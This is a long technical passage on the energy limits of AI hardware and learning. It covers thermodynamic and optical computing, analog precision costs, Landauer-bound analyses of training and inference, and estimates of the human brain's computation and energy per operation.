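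The board's noise comes from a digital chip that feeds pseudo-random currents into the circuits, not from thermal noise, so the experiment tests the mathematics of the method but not its energy use. Computing the covariance afterwards takes 432,000 multiplications, while a digital computer can invert an 8-by-8 matrix directly with about 500.

Melanson and colleagues project that a larger device would draw random samples from a Gaussian distribution faster than an Nvidia A6000 GPU above about 3,000 dimensions, and would use a tenth of the GPU's energy at 10,000. A 10,000-dimensional device would need 50 million couplings, and they assume components accurate to 16 bits, or about 15 parts per million. Each coupling on the present board can only be set to positive, negative or off.

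### Extropic's sampler

The start-up Extropic is developing a sampler made entirely of transistors. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid of cells that each hold one bit and repeatedly redraw it at random. The neighbouring bits, weighted by their couplings to the cell, set a voltage that determines the probability of drawing a 1. The randomness comes from the irregular flow of electrons through transistors that are barely switched on.

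A single grid trained on varied images works badly. Its energy landscape develops a deep valley for each kind of image, and the time to cross between valleys grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore chain up to eight grids. The first receives random bits, and each grid removes some of the noise, so no landscape needs very high barriers.

They trained this system in simulation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Each grid has 4,900 cells and redraws them all 250 times. Each grid uses a modelled 1.6 nanojoules, so an image from eight grids takes about 13 nanojoules. The most energy-efficient image generators they measured on a GPU used 61,000 and 150,000 nanojoules per image. The claim that the sampler would use about 10,000 times less energy comes from this comparison.

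The team has built the random-bit circuit and measured its energy use at 0.35 fJ per bit. That is far less than the 20 fJ that *Low-Energy Truly Random Number Generation with Superparamagnetic Tunnel Junctions for Unconventional Computing* (2017) gives for magnetic devices, but it is still 85,000 kT. The rest of the energy figure comes from a model. Jelinčič and colleagues say the model almost certainly underestimates the energy of a complete device, though they expect it to be right within a factor of ten.

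### Multiplying with light

Optical neural networks also compute with continuous signals, but they use light instead of thermal motion. Ryan Hamerly and colleagues at MIT proposed a design that encodes an input a and a parameter b as the strengths of two light waves. A half-silvered mirror combines them into two beams with strengths (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A detector responds to the square of a beam's strength, so the difference between the two detectors is

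½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)² = 2ab.

Sending many pairs one after another and letting the charge build up in the detectors adds the products together.

Tye and colleagues report a theoretical minimum for this design of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules of light per multiplication, or 12 to 1,200 kT. The lower figure is less than half the energy of one photon, which is possible because only the sum of many products is measured. A sum of 1,000 products would involve about 390 photons, and since photons arrive at random, the count would vary by about 20, or 5%. The lower figure is also below the Landauer bound for a digital 32-bit multiplier, but it doesn't break the bound because interference between light waves is reversible and erases nothing.

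The electronics use much more energy than the light. Hamerly and colleagues estimated that generating the parameters electrically would take at least 1 fJ per multiplication, although they thought existing technology could do better. One femtojoule is 200 to 20,000 times the energy of the light. At that level, the system would still be over 200 times more energy-efficient than Rubin at 8 bits, and close to the estimated limit for ordinary CMOS.

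### What precision costs

Random error in a photon count falls only with the square root of the number of photons, so halving it takes four times as much light. Thermal noise imposes the same rule on electrical signals. The voltage on a capacitor C fluctuates by about √(kT/C). To represent n bits, a signal of up to V volts must have 2ⁿ distinguishable levels, spaced V/2ⁿ apart. If the noise may be no larger than one step, then

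CV² ≥ 4ⁿ kT.

Each extra bit of precision therefore quadruples the analog energy, while the energy of a simple digital multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits. The table compares the analog minimum with Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit for ordinary CMOS.

| Bits | Analog signal, minimum | Digital multiplication, estimated CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260 kT | 51,000 kT |
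| 8 | 66,000 kT | 210,000 kT |
| 12 | 17 million kT | 460,000 kT |
| 16 | 4.3 billion kT | 820,000 kT |

Analog and digital circuits use equal energy at about 9 bits of precision. Analog circuits do better when one signal carries the sum of many products, because only the sum has to be precise. For sums of 1,000 products, they are equal at about 15 bits. Real analog circuits use more than the minimum energy assumed here, so digital circuits can use less energy at lower precision than these figures suggest.

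Analog designers concentrate on neural networks because these often tolerate a precision of 4 to 8 bits. But noise accumulates across the layers of a deep analog network because analog circuits don't restore each signal to 0 or 1 as digital gates do. Tye and colleagues warn that circuits to correct this noise could cancel the energy savings. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, calculated the effect for devices that represent bits as temperatures. Each device has a minimum error rate that no amount of energy can reduce. If that rate is one in 10,000 and the whole network is allowed to fail once in 100 runs, the network can have at most 100 layers, and the energy it needs rises without limit as it approaches that depth.

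Thermodynamic computers can also gain precision by averaging, but each extra bit takes four times as many readings. At best, 12,000 readings give an error of about 1%. Reaching 16 bits, an error of one part in 65,536, would take about 4 billion readings, which is six minutes at the board's 12 million readings per second. *Error Mitigation for Thermodynamic Computing* (2024) also uses averaging to work around the board's coarse settings. The method randomly rounds each number in the matrix up or down to an available setting, repeats this many times and pools the readings.

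*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) combines these tradeoffs into one bound. A computation spends some of its time moving the device to the right distribution and the rest taking readings. Moving faster releases more heat, and reading for less time increases the error, so for a given problem the product of heat, total time and the fraction of time spent moving the device has a minimum. Reaching the minimum requires knowing the answer in advance, though the team found procedures for inverting matrices that come fairly close without it. The theory assumes that taking readings uses no energy, but in the projection by Melanson and colleagues, the converters that take them use most of the power.

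### The choice of digital baseline

Jelinčič and colleagues compared their sampler with an Nvidia A100, a 2020 chip, doing 32-bit arithmetic at about 20 pJ per operation. Rubin's rated peak efficiency at 8 bits is 160 to 200 times better. If the image generators kept their quality at 8 bits and ran near that peak, the 10,000-fold advantage would shrink to 50- to 65-fold. Extropic's circuits would also improve with a newer manufacturing process, so the ratio for equally modern chips is probably between those figures and 10,000. Other specialised hardware has made similar gains without thermal noise. *ASSERT* (2026) cites an in-memory computing system for image generation that is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia RTX 3090.

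A digital chip could also run Extropic's method. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* lists figures for a reprogrammable digital chip (FPGA) that work out to 1.7 pJ per random bit drawn. If such a chip could handle twelve neighbours per cell at that energy, it would use about 16,000 nanojoules per image, a quarter of the best GPU result. Some of the projected gain therefore comes from the algorithm and from dedicated hardware. Digital samplers are also much larger so far. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes one with a million random bits, while the largest system in the Extropic simulations had about 50,000.

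A weak baseline can greatly inflate a reported speedup. In *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, Chao, Tu and colleagues (October 2026) factored a number 33,000 times faster than a standard software method. A factor of 3,000 came from describing the problem with two continuous variables instead of 133 binary ones, which helped just as much on an ordinary processor. Their hardware, an FPGA that uses digital random numbers, contributed the other factor of 11.

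Whitelam's baseline of 1 pJ comes from a 2014 source but is only about four or five times too high for Rubin at 8 bits. The accuracy gap in the first study matters about as much, because a linear classifier that scores about 90% on MNIST needs 7,840 multiplications, less than a third as many as the network.

The tasks are also very small, and the advantage may not hold for larger ones. When Jelinčič and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they had to add a conventional neural network to translate between pixels and bits. That network was a tenth of the size of a purely conventional generator of equal quality, so the estimated energy saving fell from 10,000-fold to about tenfold.

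### Wires, converters and memory

Whitelam's figure of 10⁵ kT covers the energy of the inputs, the couplings and the moving units. The table compares it with the energy of parts that a complete machine would probably need.

| Item | Energy |
|---|---|
| One classification, Whitelam's estimate | 10⁵ kT |
| One random bit from Extropic's measured circuit | 8.5 × 10⁴ kT |
| Switching a one-millimetre wire once at 0.7 V | 1.2 × 10⁷ kT |
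| Reading ten outputs at 0.5 pJ each | 1.2 × 10⁹ kT |
| The digital network's arithmetic, Whitelam's estimate | 5 × 10¹² kT |
| Fetching the image from high-bandwidth memory | 10¹³ kT |

The 0.5 pJ per reading comes from the converter power that Melanson and colleagues assume for their future device, if each cell has its own converter. Using that much energy to read each output would cut the device's energy advantage from a factor of 50 million to about 4,000. If both machines also had to fetch the image from memory, at the measured 6.9 pJ per bit, the thermodynamic computer would use only about a third less energy than the digital one. Wiring a sensor directly to the device would avoid the memory fetch.

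Extropic's estimate includes wires, but it assumes signals of only about 0.1 V between neighbouring cells. By the team's formula, these signals account for about 0.8 fJ of the 1.3 fJ that each cell uses per draw. At 0.7 V they would use 38 fJ, and the advantage over the GPU would drop to a factor of roughly 300. The cells run at about 10 megahertz, which makes low voltages easier to use than in a fast processor.

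Programming the couplings could take even more energy. A grid with twelve connections per cell has about 29,000 couplings. Loading them from high-bandwidth memory at 8 bits each would take 1.6 microjoules, 1,000 times the energy needed to run the grid once. Jelinčič and colleagues assume that users will load the couplings once and then generate many images, which is reasonable if each of the eight grids has its own circuits.

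### A fair comparison on a large model

A fair test would give a thermodynamic computer and a digital one the same task and require the same quality of output, such as equal accuracy at predicting unseen text. The digital machine would be a current chip, using the lowest precision that preserves this quality and serving many users at once. Both machines would run at the same speed, and the measurements would include the energy used by memory, converters, control circuits and noise sources. The test should compare energy per token or per image rather than per operation, because the two machines perform different operations.

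The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 0.22 joules per token when serving 56 users. A machine 10,000 times more efficient would use 22 microjoules. The model produces about 50 million intermediate values per token, and converting them all to digital form at 0.5 picojoules each would take 25 microjoules, more than the machine's total. Most of the values would therefore have to stay in analog form from one layer to the next, and noise would accumulate.

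The parameters would also have to stay in place, because reading them from memory takes 0.07 joules per token even when each read serves 56 users. Extropic's planned cells measure 6 micrometres across and hold about six separate couplings each. At that density, 70 billion couplings would cover 0.42 square metres of silicon, or about 500 of the largest chips manufacturers can print in one piece.

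## The least energy needed to learn and to use what was learned

The energy a real device uses depends on its design, but a few physicists have looked for lower limits on the energy needed for learning that would apply to any machine that sets its parameters from data. The minimums they have found are tiny and depend heavily on what happens to the machine's memory.

### Information learned and entropy produced

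Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, modelled a single artificial neuron that learns to answer yes or no. It receives many inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more likely the neuron is to answer yes. Each weight is a physical quantity that thermal noise jostles and a spring-like force keeps near zero. Learning applies another force, which pushes the weights towards values that give correct answers. Goldt and Seifert proved that

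k × (information learned) ≤ ΔS + Q/T,

where ΔS is the entropy the weights have gained and Q is the heat they have released. The information learned is how much the neuron's answers reveal about the correct ones, at most ln 2 (one bit) per example.

Heat alone therefore doesn't limit learning. In the simplest case, a neuron with one weight learns one answer, and a force on the weight is strong enough to make the neuron right about 99% of the time. Applying the force suddenly releases 12.5 kT of heat. Building it up over 100 times the weight's natural response time releases only 0.25 kT, and building it up more slowly releases even less. But the weight now sits in one of two places, depending on the answer, so its entropy has risen by about k ln 2. Slow learning postpones the heat associated with this entropy until the weight is cleared to learn something new, which releases at least about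 kT ln 2.

Learning rules differ in how close they come to this bound. Hebbian learning strengthens a weight when its input agrees with the correct answer and weakens it otherwise. In large networks it never reaches the bound, however slowly it runs. If the neuron has to memorise as many random examples as it has weights, it gets at most 84% of them right, so it learns at most 0.37 bits per example.

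A neuron that memorises examples may still fail on new ones. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) studies a neuron that learns a general rule from examples and then applies it to new inputs. Each weight must produce at least as much entropy as the information the neuron gains about one new answer. This minimum is 0.37k per weight for a neuron that is right 90% of the time and 0.69k for one that is always right. The minimum total grows with the number of weights, even though each answer is only one bit.

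In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use the bound to show that a machine that keeps reusing its memory can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2), or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, per joule. They also show why the limit requires reuse. A reversible machine supplied with blank memory can copy data into it while releasing almost no heat, and the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted.

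By one estimate, enlarging Pythia, an open language model, from 410 million to 1 billion parameters gained about 0.1 bits per joule. That figure adds up the improvement in prediction over a billion tokens of text, but the number of tokens is arbitrary, and a trillion would have given 100 bits per joule. The size of a model gives a firmer limit. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B can hold at most 6.5 trillion bits, and its training used 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. It therefore learned at most 0.08 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the maximum.

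### Fitting a line

Most computers don't let their parameters drift under thermal noise. They load data as digital numbers, calculate, and clear their memory. D'Ambrosia and colleagues worked out the least energy such a machine needs for a very simple learning task, fitting a line y = wx through noisy data points. The best slope is Σxy/Σx². If the machine keeps only this slope and erases the data, the minimum is

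energy ≥ kT ln 2 × [n H(x, y) − H(w)],

where n is the number of data points, H(x, y) is the entropy of one point in bits and H(w) is the entropy of the stored slope.

A floating-point number usually contains less information than its length in bits. D'Ambrosia and colleagues calculated that a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero has an entropy of about p + 2.46 bits, where p is the number of significant bits. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, so its entropy is about 26.5 bits out of 32. The missing bits are mostly in the exponent, which is easy to predict because most of the numbers are similar in size. Adding exponent bits therefore barely raises the minimum energy, while each extra significant bit raises it by kT ln 2 per number.

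If signal and noise are equally strong, a data point of two FP32 numbers has an entropy of 52.4 bits, and erasing it releases at least 36 kT, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. For a million points, the minimum is 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Storing the slope reduces this by less than one part in a million, so the minimum depends almost entirely on the amount of data. Erasing less noisy data takes slightly less energy, because x then predicts more of y.

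Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps, using a small batch of data each time. For the line, one step is

w → w − (η/B) Σ (wx − y)x,

where B is the number of points in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The machine erases the batch and the old slope, then keeps the new slope. Each slope counts as a saving in one step and a cost in the next, so all but the last cancel. After m steps the minimum is

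energy ≥ kT ln 2 × [mB H(x, y) − H(w_final)].

The least energy needed for gradient descent is nearly the same as for the exact formula with the same number of points, but gradient descent generally needs more points to get as close to the right slope.

These formulas give the minimum energy needed to discard data, which a machine can avoid doing. D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible algorithms exist for both methods. AI companies usually keep their training data, so a reversible machine could in principle clear its working copy by comparing it with the stored original, without releasing heat. The minimum therefore applies to machines that erase each batch without using the original, as present machines do.

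### When more data is not worth its energy

More data improves the slope by less and less, while the energy per point stays the same. With noise of variance 1, the average squared error on new data is (n − 1)/(n − 2), which approaches 1 but never goes below it. D'Ambrosia and colleagues assume that revenue from the model is inversely proportional to this error. If the revenue could reach at most v and the energy for one point costs c, the most profitable number of points is about

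n = 1 + √(v/c).

Making energy 100 times more expensive therefore cuts the best dataset to a tenth of its size.

For a model that could earn at most $10, with electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the best dataset at the Landauer bound would have about 5 × 10¹³ points. On present hardware, reading two FP32 numbers from high-bandwidth memory takes 0.44 nanojoules, which alone would reduce the best dataset to about 900 million points. The trade-off is real, but the Landauer bound is far too low to affect the choice of dataset size today.

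Using the fitted line takes almost no energy in principle. Multiplying x by a fixed slope is reversible, apart from rounding, because dividing by the slope recovers x. A larger model usually loses information, since many images can produce the same answer, such as "cat".

A memory full of predictable bits can supply energy, because letting the bits become random turns heat from the surroundings into work. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) analyses engines that do this by predicting a sequence bit by bit. An engine gains kT ln(2q) of work from each bit, where q is the probability it had assigned to the bit that arrived. If it assigns 90% probability to each prediction, it gains 0.59 kT when the prediction is right and loses 1.61 kT when it is wrong. Such an engine gains an average of 0.37 kT per bit if 90% of its predictions are right,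 but loses an average of 0.07 kT per bit if only 70% are.

The engine that extracts the most work from its training data is the one whose model gives that data the highest probability, which is a standard goal in machine learning. An engine that only memorised its training data would do very badly on anything new, because it would give the new data a probability of zero. Boyd and colleagues prevent this by adding an energy penalty for complexity during training. The energy gained is too small to power anything. A language model that removed 15 bits of uncertainty per token would gain at most 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules from each.

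### A network made of springs

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, considers a machine that never stores digital bits while it computes. Each unit of the network is a physical quantity x that can vary continuously, and a spring pulls it towards the value the network should calculate. The total energy is

E = Σ ½κ [xᵢ − f(Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)]²,

where κ is the stiffness of the springs, f is a function such as ReLU, and the inner sum runs over the units of the previous layer. When someone fixes the input, the energy is zero only if every unit has its correct value. The network finds the answer by relaxing, as a stretched spring does when released.

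Thermal noise spreads each unit around its correct value by the same amount, whatever that value is. As a result, the network's free energy (the energy it could turn into work at a fixed temperature) is the same for every input and every set of weights. Changing the input very slowly therefore takes no net work, so inference has no minimum energy requirement. Landauer's bound doesn't apply because the network has only one resting state for each input and never merges two states into one.

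From the optimal-transport bound, Tkachenko derives a minimum for inference at a finite speed:

E ≥ kT × d × Γ × τ_L/τ,

where d is the number of units in the widest layer and τ is the time allowed for changing the input. The fidelity, Γ, compares the squared distance that units move with the variance of the thermal noise. τ_L is roughly the time a disturbance takes to spread through the network, and it grows with the square of the number of layers. Tkachenko argues that a network with higher fidelity also takes longer to settle, and that at the fastest useful speed the two effects cancel, leaving about kT per unit of the widest layer.

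The multiplications add nothing to this minimum because the springs perform them. A digital machine that erases bits at every operation uses energy for each weight, while the spring network needs it only for the units that move. Large models have 10,000 to 100,000 times more weights than units.

Tkachenko tested the formulas on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits. The work needed for slow inference was within 4% of the minimum. Changing the input faster than the network could respond took less work, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the units never reached their new positions.

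### Energy per token

Tkachenko compares the spring network with current hardware for a language model with 65 billion parameters. A digital machine performs 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If each operation erased 16 bits at the Landauer bound, a token would take 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ joules. For the spring network, Tkachenko assumes a million moving units and a fidelity of about 10.

| Machine | Energy per token | Orders of magnitude below 1 joule |
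|---|---|---|
| Present hardware | about 1 J | 0 |
| Digital, 16 erased bits per operation, at the Landauer bound | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ J | 8.2 |
| Spring network, 10 kT per unit | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 13.4 |
| Spring network, kT per unit | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 14.4 |
| Spring network, infinitely slow | 0 | no limit |

In the text, Tkachenko puts the spring network's energy 5 orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure and 13 below present hardware, which matches the row for 10 kT per unit. Tkachenko's own table rounds the energies to 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁴ joules, so the gaps there look like 6 and 14.

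The formula counts only the units in the widest layer, so the figure of a million units doesn't fit it. The widest layer of the 65-billion-parameter Llama model has 22,016 units, which would need 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at kT per unit. A million is more realistic because units in every layer have to move. Deep networks may need even more energy. AlMasri calculated that the total for devices that compute with heat could grow as the cube of the number of layers if each layer strongly amplifies the noise of the one before.

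The comparison also favours the spring network because it holds that network to a lower precision. At a fidelity of 10, the noise is about a third as large as the signal, which gives less than 2 bits of precision, while the digital machine works with 16. By the earlier rule for analog signals, each unit needs at least 256 kT for 4-bit precision and 66,000 kT for 8-bit precision. If the digital machine also erased only 4 or 8 bits per operation, the spring network's advantage at the same speed would be a factor of about 1,400 at 4 bits and only 11 at 8 bits, though a slower spring network would do better.

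Tkachenko concludes that an analog network can use less energy than a digital one for reasons unrelated to better engineering. This conclusion holds for digital machines that erase information at every operation. A reversible chip running the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would erase only about 1.6 billion bits per token, which takes at least 4.6 × 10⁻¹² joules. This minimum is about 1,300 times lower than the Landauer figure in the table, and undoing more of the calculation would reduce it further.

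### Writing the parameters

To train the spring network, someone fixes both the input and the correct output. The springs usually can't all relax, and their remaining energy measures the network's error. The strain pushes on every weight in the direction that would reduce the error. It also passes backwards from layer to layer, following the same equations as backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each parameter. The network trains itself if the weights can slowly give way to the strain.

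Many other physical learning schemes compare the network's behaviour when its output is free with its behaviour when the output is fixed, so the machine must store one while producing the other. *Temporal Contrastive Learning through implicit non equilibrium memory* derives a Landauer-like energy requirement for this comparison and finds that releasing more heat improves learning. Tkachenko's network doesn't need the comparison because it exerts no force on the weights when its output is free.

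Training the spring network releases heat when the units move from one example to the next and when the weights settle. Changing the examples more slowly reduces the heat from the units but not the heat from the weights. Thermal noise gives each weight about ½kT of energy, which blurs its position. For the weights to hold anything more than noise, training has to lower the network's average energy by at least about kT per weight, and that energy becomes heat. Examples that pull a weight in opposite directions add more heat.

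At kT per parameter, training a 671-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ joules in total, or 2 × 10⁻²² joules per token over 15 trillion tokens. A digital machine at the Landauer bound would need about 10⁻⁸ joules per token, or 43 watt-hours in total, about what a laptop battery holds. Current hardware uses roughly 0.1 joules per token.

One kT per weight is only enough for learning to begin. The table gives the best accuracy in Tkachenko's simulation, calculated from the curve fitted to the results. The left-hand column leaves out the extra heat from conflicting examples.

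| Heat released per weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 kT | 18% |
| 100 kT | 53% |
| 1,000 kT | 73% |
| 10,000 kT | 87% |
| no limit | 91% |

Random guessing would score 10%. If a large model also needed 10,000 kT per weight, training it would take only 28 microjoules, but nobody knows whether a result from 1,510 weights applies to hundreds of billions.

The first version of Tkachenko's theory, from 2025, put the minimum energy at 2 kT per parameter for every training example. The 2026 revision counts each parameter only once, which lowers the minimum for this model by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³. The first version assumed that thermal noise must not exceed the random variation between examples, while the revision requires only that the final weights be distinguishable from the noise.

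Even the revised minimum applies only to weights that settle by themselves, like a ball rolling downhill. In Goldt and Seifert's one-weight example, an outside force guides the weight slowly to its new position, which eliminates the heat. A machine that guided every weight this way might also avoid the heat, but it would need to control billions of forces without wasting energy.

*Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues, 2023) applies similar mathematics to the training algorithm instead of the hardware. It treats training as an imaginary physical process in which the fall in the network's error corresponds to heat. In the simplest case, the shortest possible training time is the squared distance the parameters move divided by the fall in error. Small image-recognition networks trained inefficiently at first, then stayed within a constant factor of this limit. The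 result applies to the number of training steps, and therefore of operations, but not to the energy each operation uses.

Tkachenko concludes that the energy thermodynamics requires a neural network to use depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The work of D'Ambrosia and colleagues supports this for digital machines, since the minimum energy in their analysis comes entirely from erasing stored data. For the spring network, it is true only at extremely low speeds. At the fastest useful speed, moving the units takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per training token, roughly 100 million times more than writing the weights.

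### Attention, storage and copies

The spring network has no attention layers or normalisation, so it can't yet represent the language models in the comparison. Tkachenko also leaves out the springs' connections, the converters and the control circuits, which use most of the energy in real analog devices. Whitelam's simulated digit recogniser, for example, would use up to about 1,400 kT per unit, even without converters.

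The free energy in the model doesn't depend on the weights, so thermal noise would gradually scramble them once the training forces stopped. The first version suggests training at a higher temperature than the network later runs at, so that the weights move freely during training and hardly at all afterwards. The revision says that the weights need some kind of latch but doesn't include the latch's energy. If a weight took 16 bits to store and each bit dissipated the full 63 kT of a reliable barrier once, latching would add about 1,000 kT per weight, less than the heat of accurate training in the simulation.

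Digital models are also much easier to copy. A company can train a model once and run it on thousands of machines. At 8 bits per parameter, sending a 671-billion-parameter model through present memory takes about 37 joules, and the Landauer minimum for preparing the blank memory is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Each new spring network would have to be trained from scratch, unless someone could measure all the weights of a trained network and set them in the new one. At 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, repeating the training on all 15 trillion tokens would take about 0.6 joules per machine, or 40 million times the Landauer minimum for a digital copy.

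## The human brain as a comparison

The human brain learns on about 20 watts, while an H100 GPU is rated at 700, so engineers often cite the brain as proof that computers could be far more efficient. The comparison depends on how many operations the brain performs per second and how many it needs to learn something, and nobody can measure either number directly.

### Counting the brain's operations

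The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Measuring the brain's computation in FLOP requires a rule for converting this activity into floating-point operations, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

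The most widely used estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. The report estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The true minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build another one. The steel bridge has no bricks to count, so the answer may be a sufficient number, but a better design might need fewer.

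The main method counts spikes arriving at synapses. According to Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. In a simple model, each arrival takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per arrival for possible complications raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Of the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty, one comes from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the arithmetic per arrival.

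Modeling when each neuron fires is estimated to take a further 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which also totals between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Learning changes the synapses over time, and Carlsmith thinks the computation this requires plausibly falls within the same range, though this is a large source of uncertainty. Carlsmith expects the brain's slower chemical signals and cells other than neurons to add little.

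Neurons probably fire more slowly than many older estimates assumed, because the brain's energy supply is limited. A spike in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses about 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The supply allows the average cortical neuron only about one spike every six seconds.

Other methods give very different answers:

| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
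|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses, 1–100 FLOP each | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from edge and motion detection in the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Energy limit, 20 watts at the Landauer bound | at most 7 × 10²¹ |

The two retina estimates start from the computation done by the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye and multiply it by 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether they scale by mass, neurons, synapses or something else. The lower estimate covers only edge and motion detection, but the retina also adapts to changing light and anticipates movement. The higher one may include arithmetic that the neural networks use but the task doesn't need. Carlsmith gives both less weight than the synapse count.

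Image recognition gives a much lower figure. The small neural network EfficientNet-B2 classifies a picture with about 10⁹ FLOP, so matching a person's rate of ten pictures per second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The primary visual cortex has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. If this region did nothing but classify pictures, scaling up by neuron count would give only about 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second for the whole brain. But the region also contributes to prediction, movement and learning, and the networks still make mistakes that people don't.

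The Landauer bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so the brain can't perform more irreversible operations than that. It probably performs far fewer. The physicist David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that this method would greatly overestimate the brain's computation, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*). Another physicist, Jess Riedel, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*).

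Simulating the brain's biology in detail is a different task and takes more arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists older estimates of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for their chemistry. The last two exceed the energy limit, so the brain itself can't be doing that much irreversible computing.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Later writers have mostly stayed close to this figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵, and Sharma uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Sharma says that counting spikes at synapses gives the bottom of that range. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, so Sharma's range probably starts too high.

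*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) puts the brain's computing power at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, an outlier among estimates. Ma and Guo simulated networks of up to 15,600 model neurons, counted the repeating patterns of electrical activity the networks could produce, and extrapolated to the whole brain. They claim that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. If all of the brain's 20 watts went into this computing, each FLOP would have to erase about 850 bits for that claim to hold. The figure is a theoretical maximum, and it conflicts with measurements of the energy that nerve signals use.

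### Energy per operation

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by its operations per second gives its energy per operation. The last column compares the brain with Nvidia's Rubin chip, which uses about 0.10 to 0.13 pJ per operation at its peak 8-bit rating.

| Operations per second | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer bound | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 pJ | 670 million | 15–19 times worse |
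| 10¹⁴ | 0.2 pJ | 67 million | 1.5–1.9 times worse |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 fJ | 6.7 million | 5–7 times better |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 fJ | 670,000 | 50–70 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.2 fJ | 67,000 | 500–700 times better |

The chip and the brain would use the same energy per operation if the brain performed about 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That rate is well inside the plausible range, so nobody can say whether the best chips of 2026 use more or less energy per operation than the brain. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) counted one operation per spike arriving at a synapse and estimated that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in that comparison performed fewer than 3.5 trillion, but Rubin's 8-bit rating is higher than that.

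However, peak ratings overstate how efficient chips are in use. The Llama training run used 2 pJ per operation. The brain is about 100 times more efficient than that if it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and about equally efficient even if it performs only 10¹³. Sharma makes a similar allowance and estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient, though this depends on the high count of the brain's operations.

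A study of blowflies cited in *Brain activity and cognition* found that nerve signals carrying visual information use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, roughly 17 million times the Landauer bound. The review equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, but that many would release less than 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The original study, by Simon Laughlin and colleagues in 1998, gave 10,000 ATP for a bit crossing a single synapse and 1 to 10 million for a bit carried by a whole cell's signal. A chip also uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to switch one millimetre of wire at 0.7 V, although the review describes neurons as much more efficient than modern computers.

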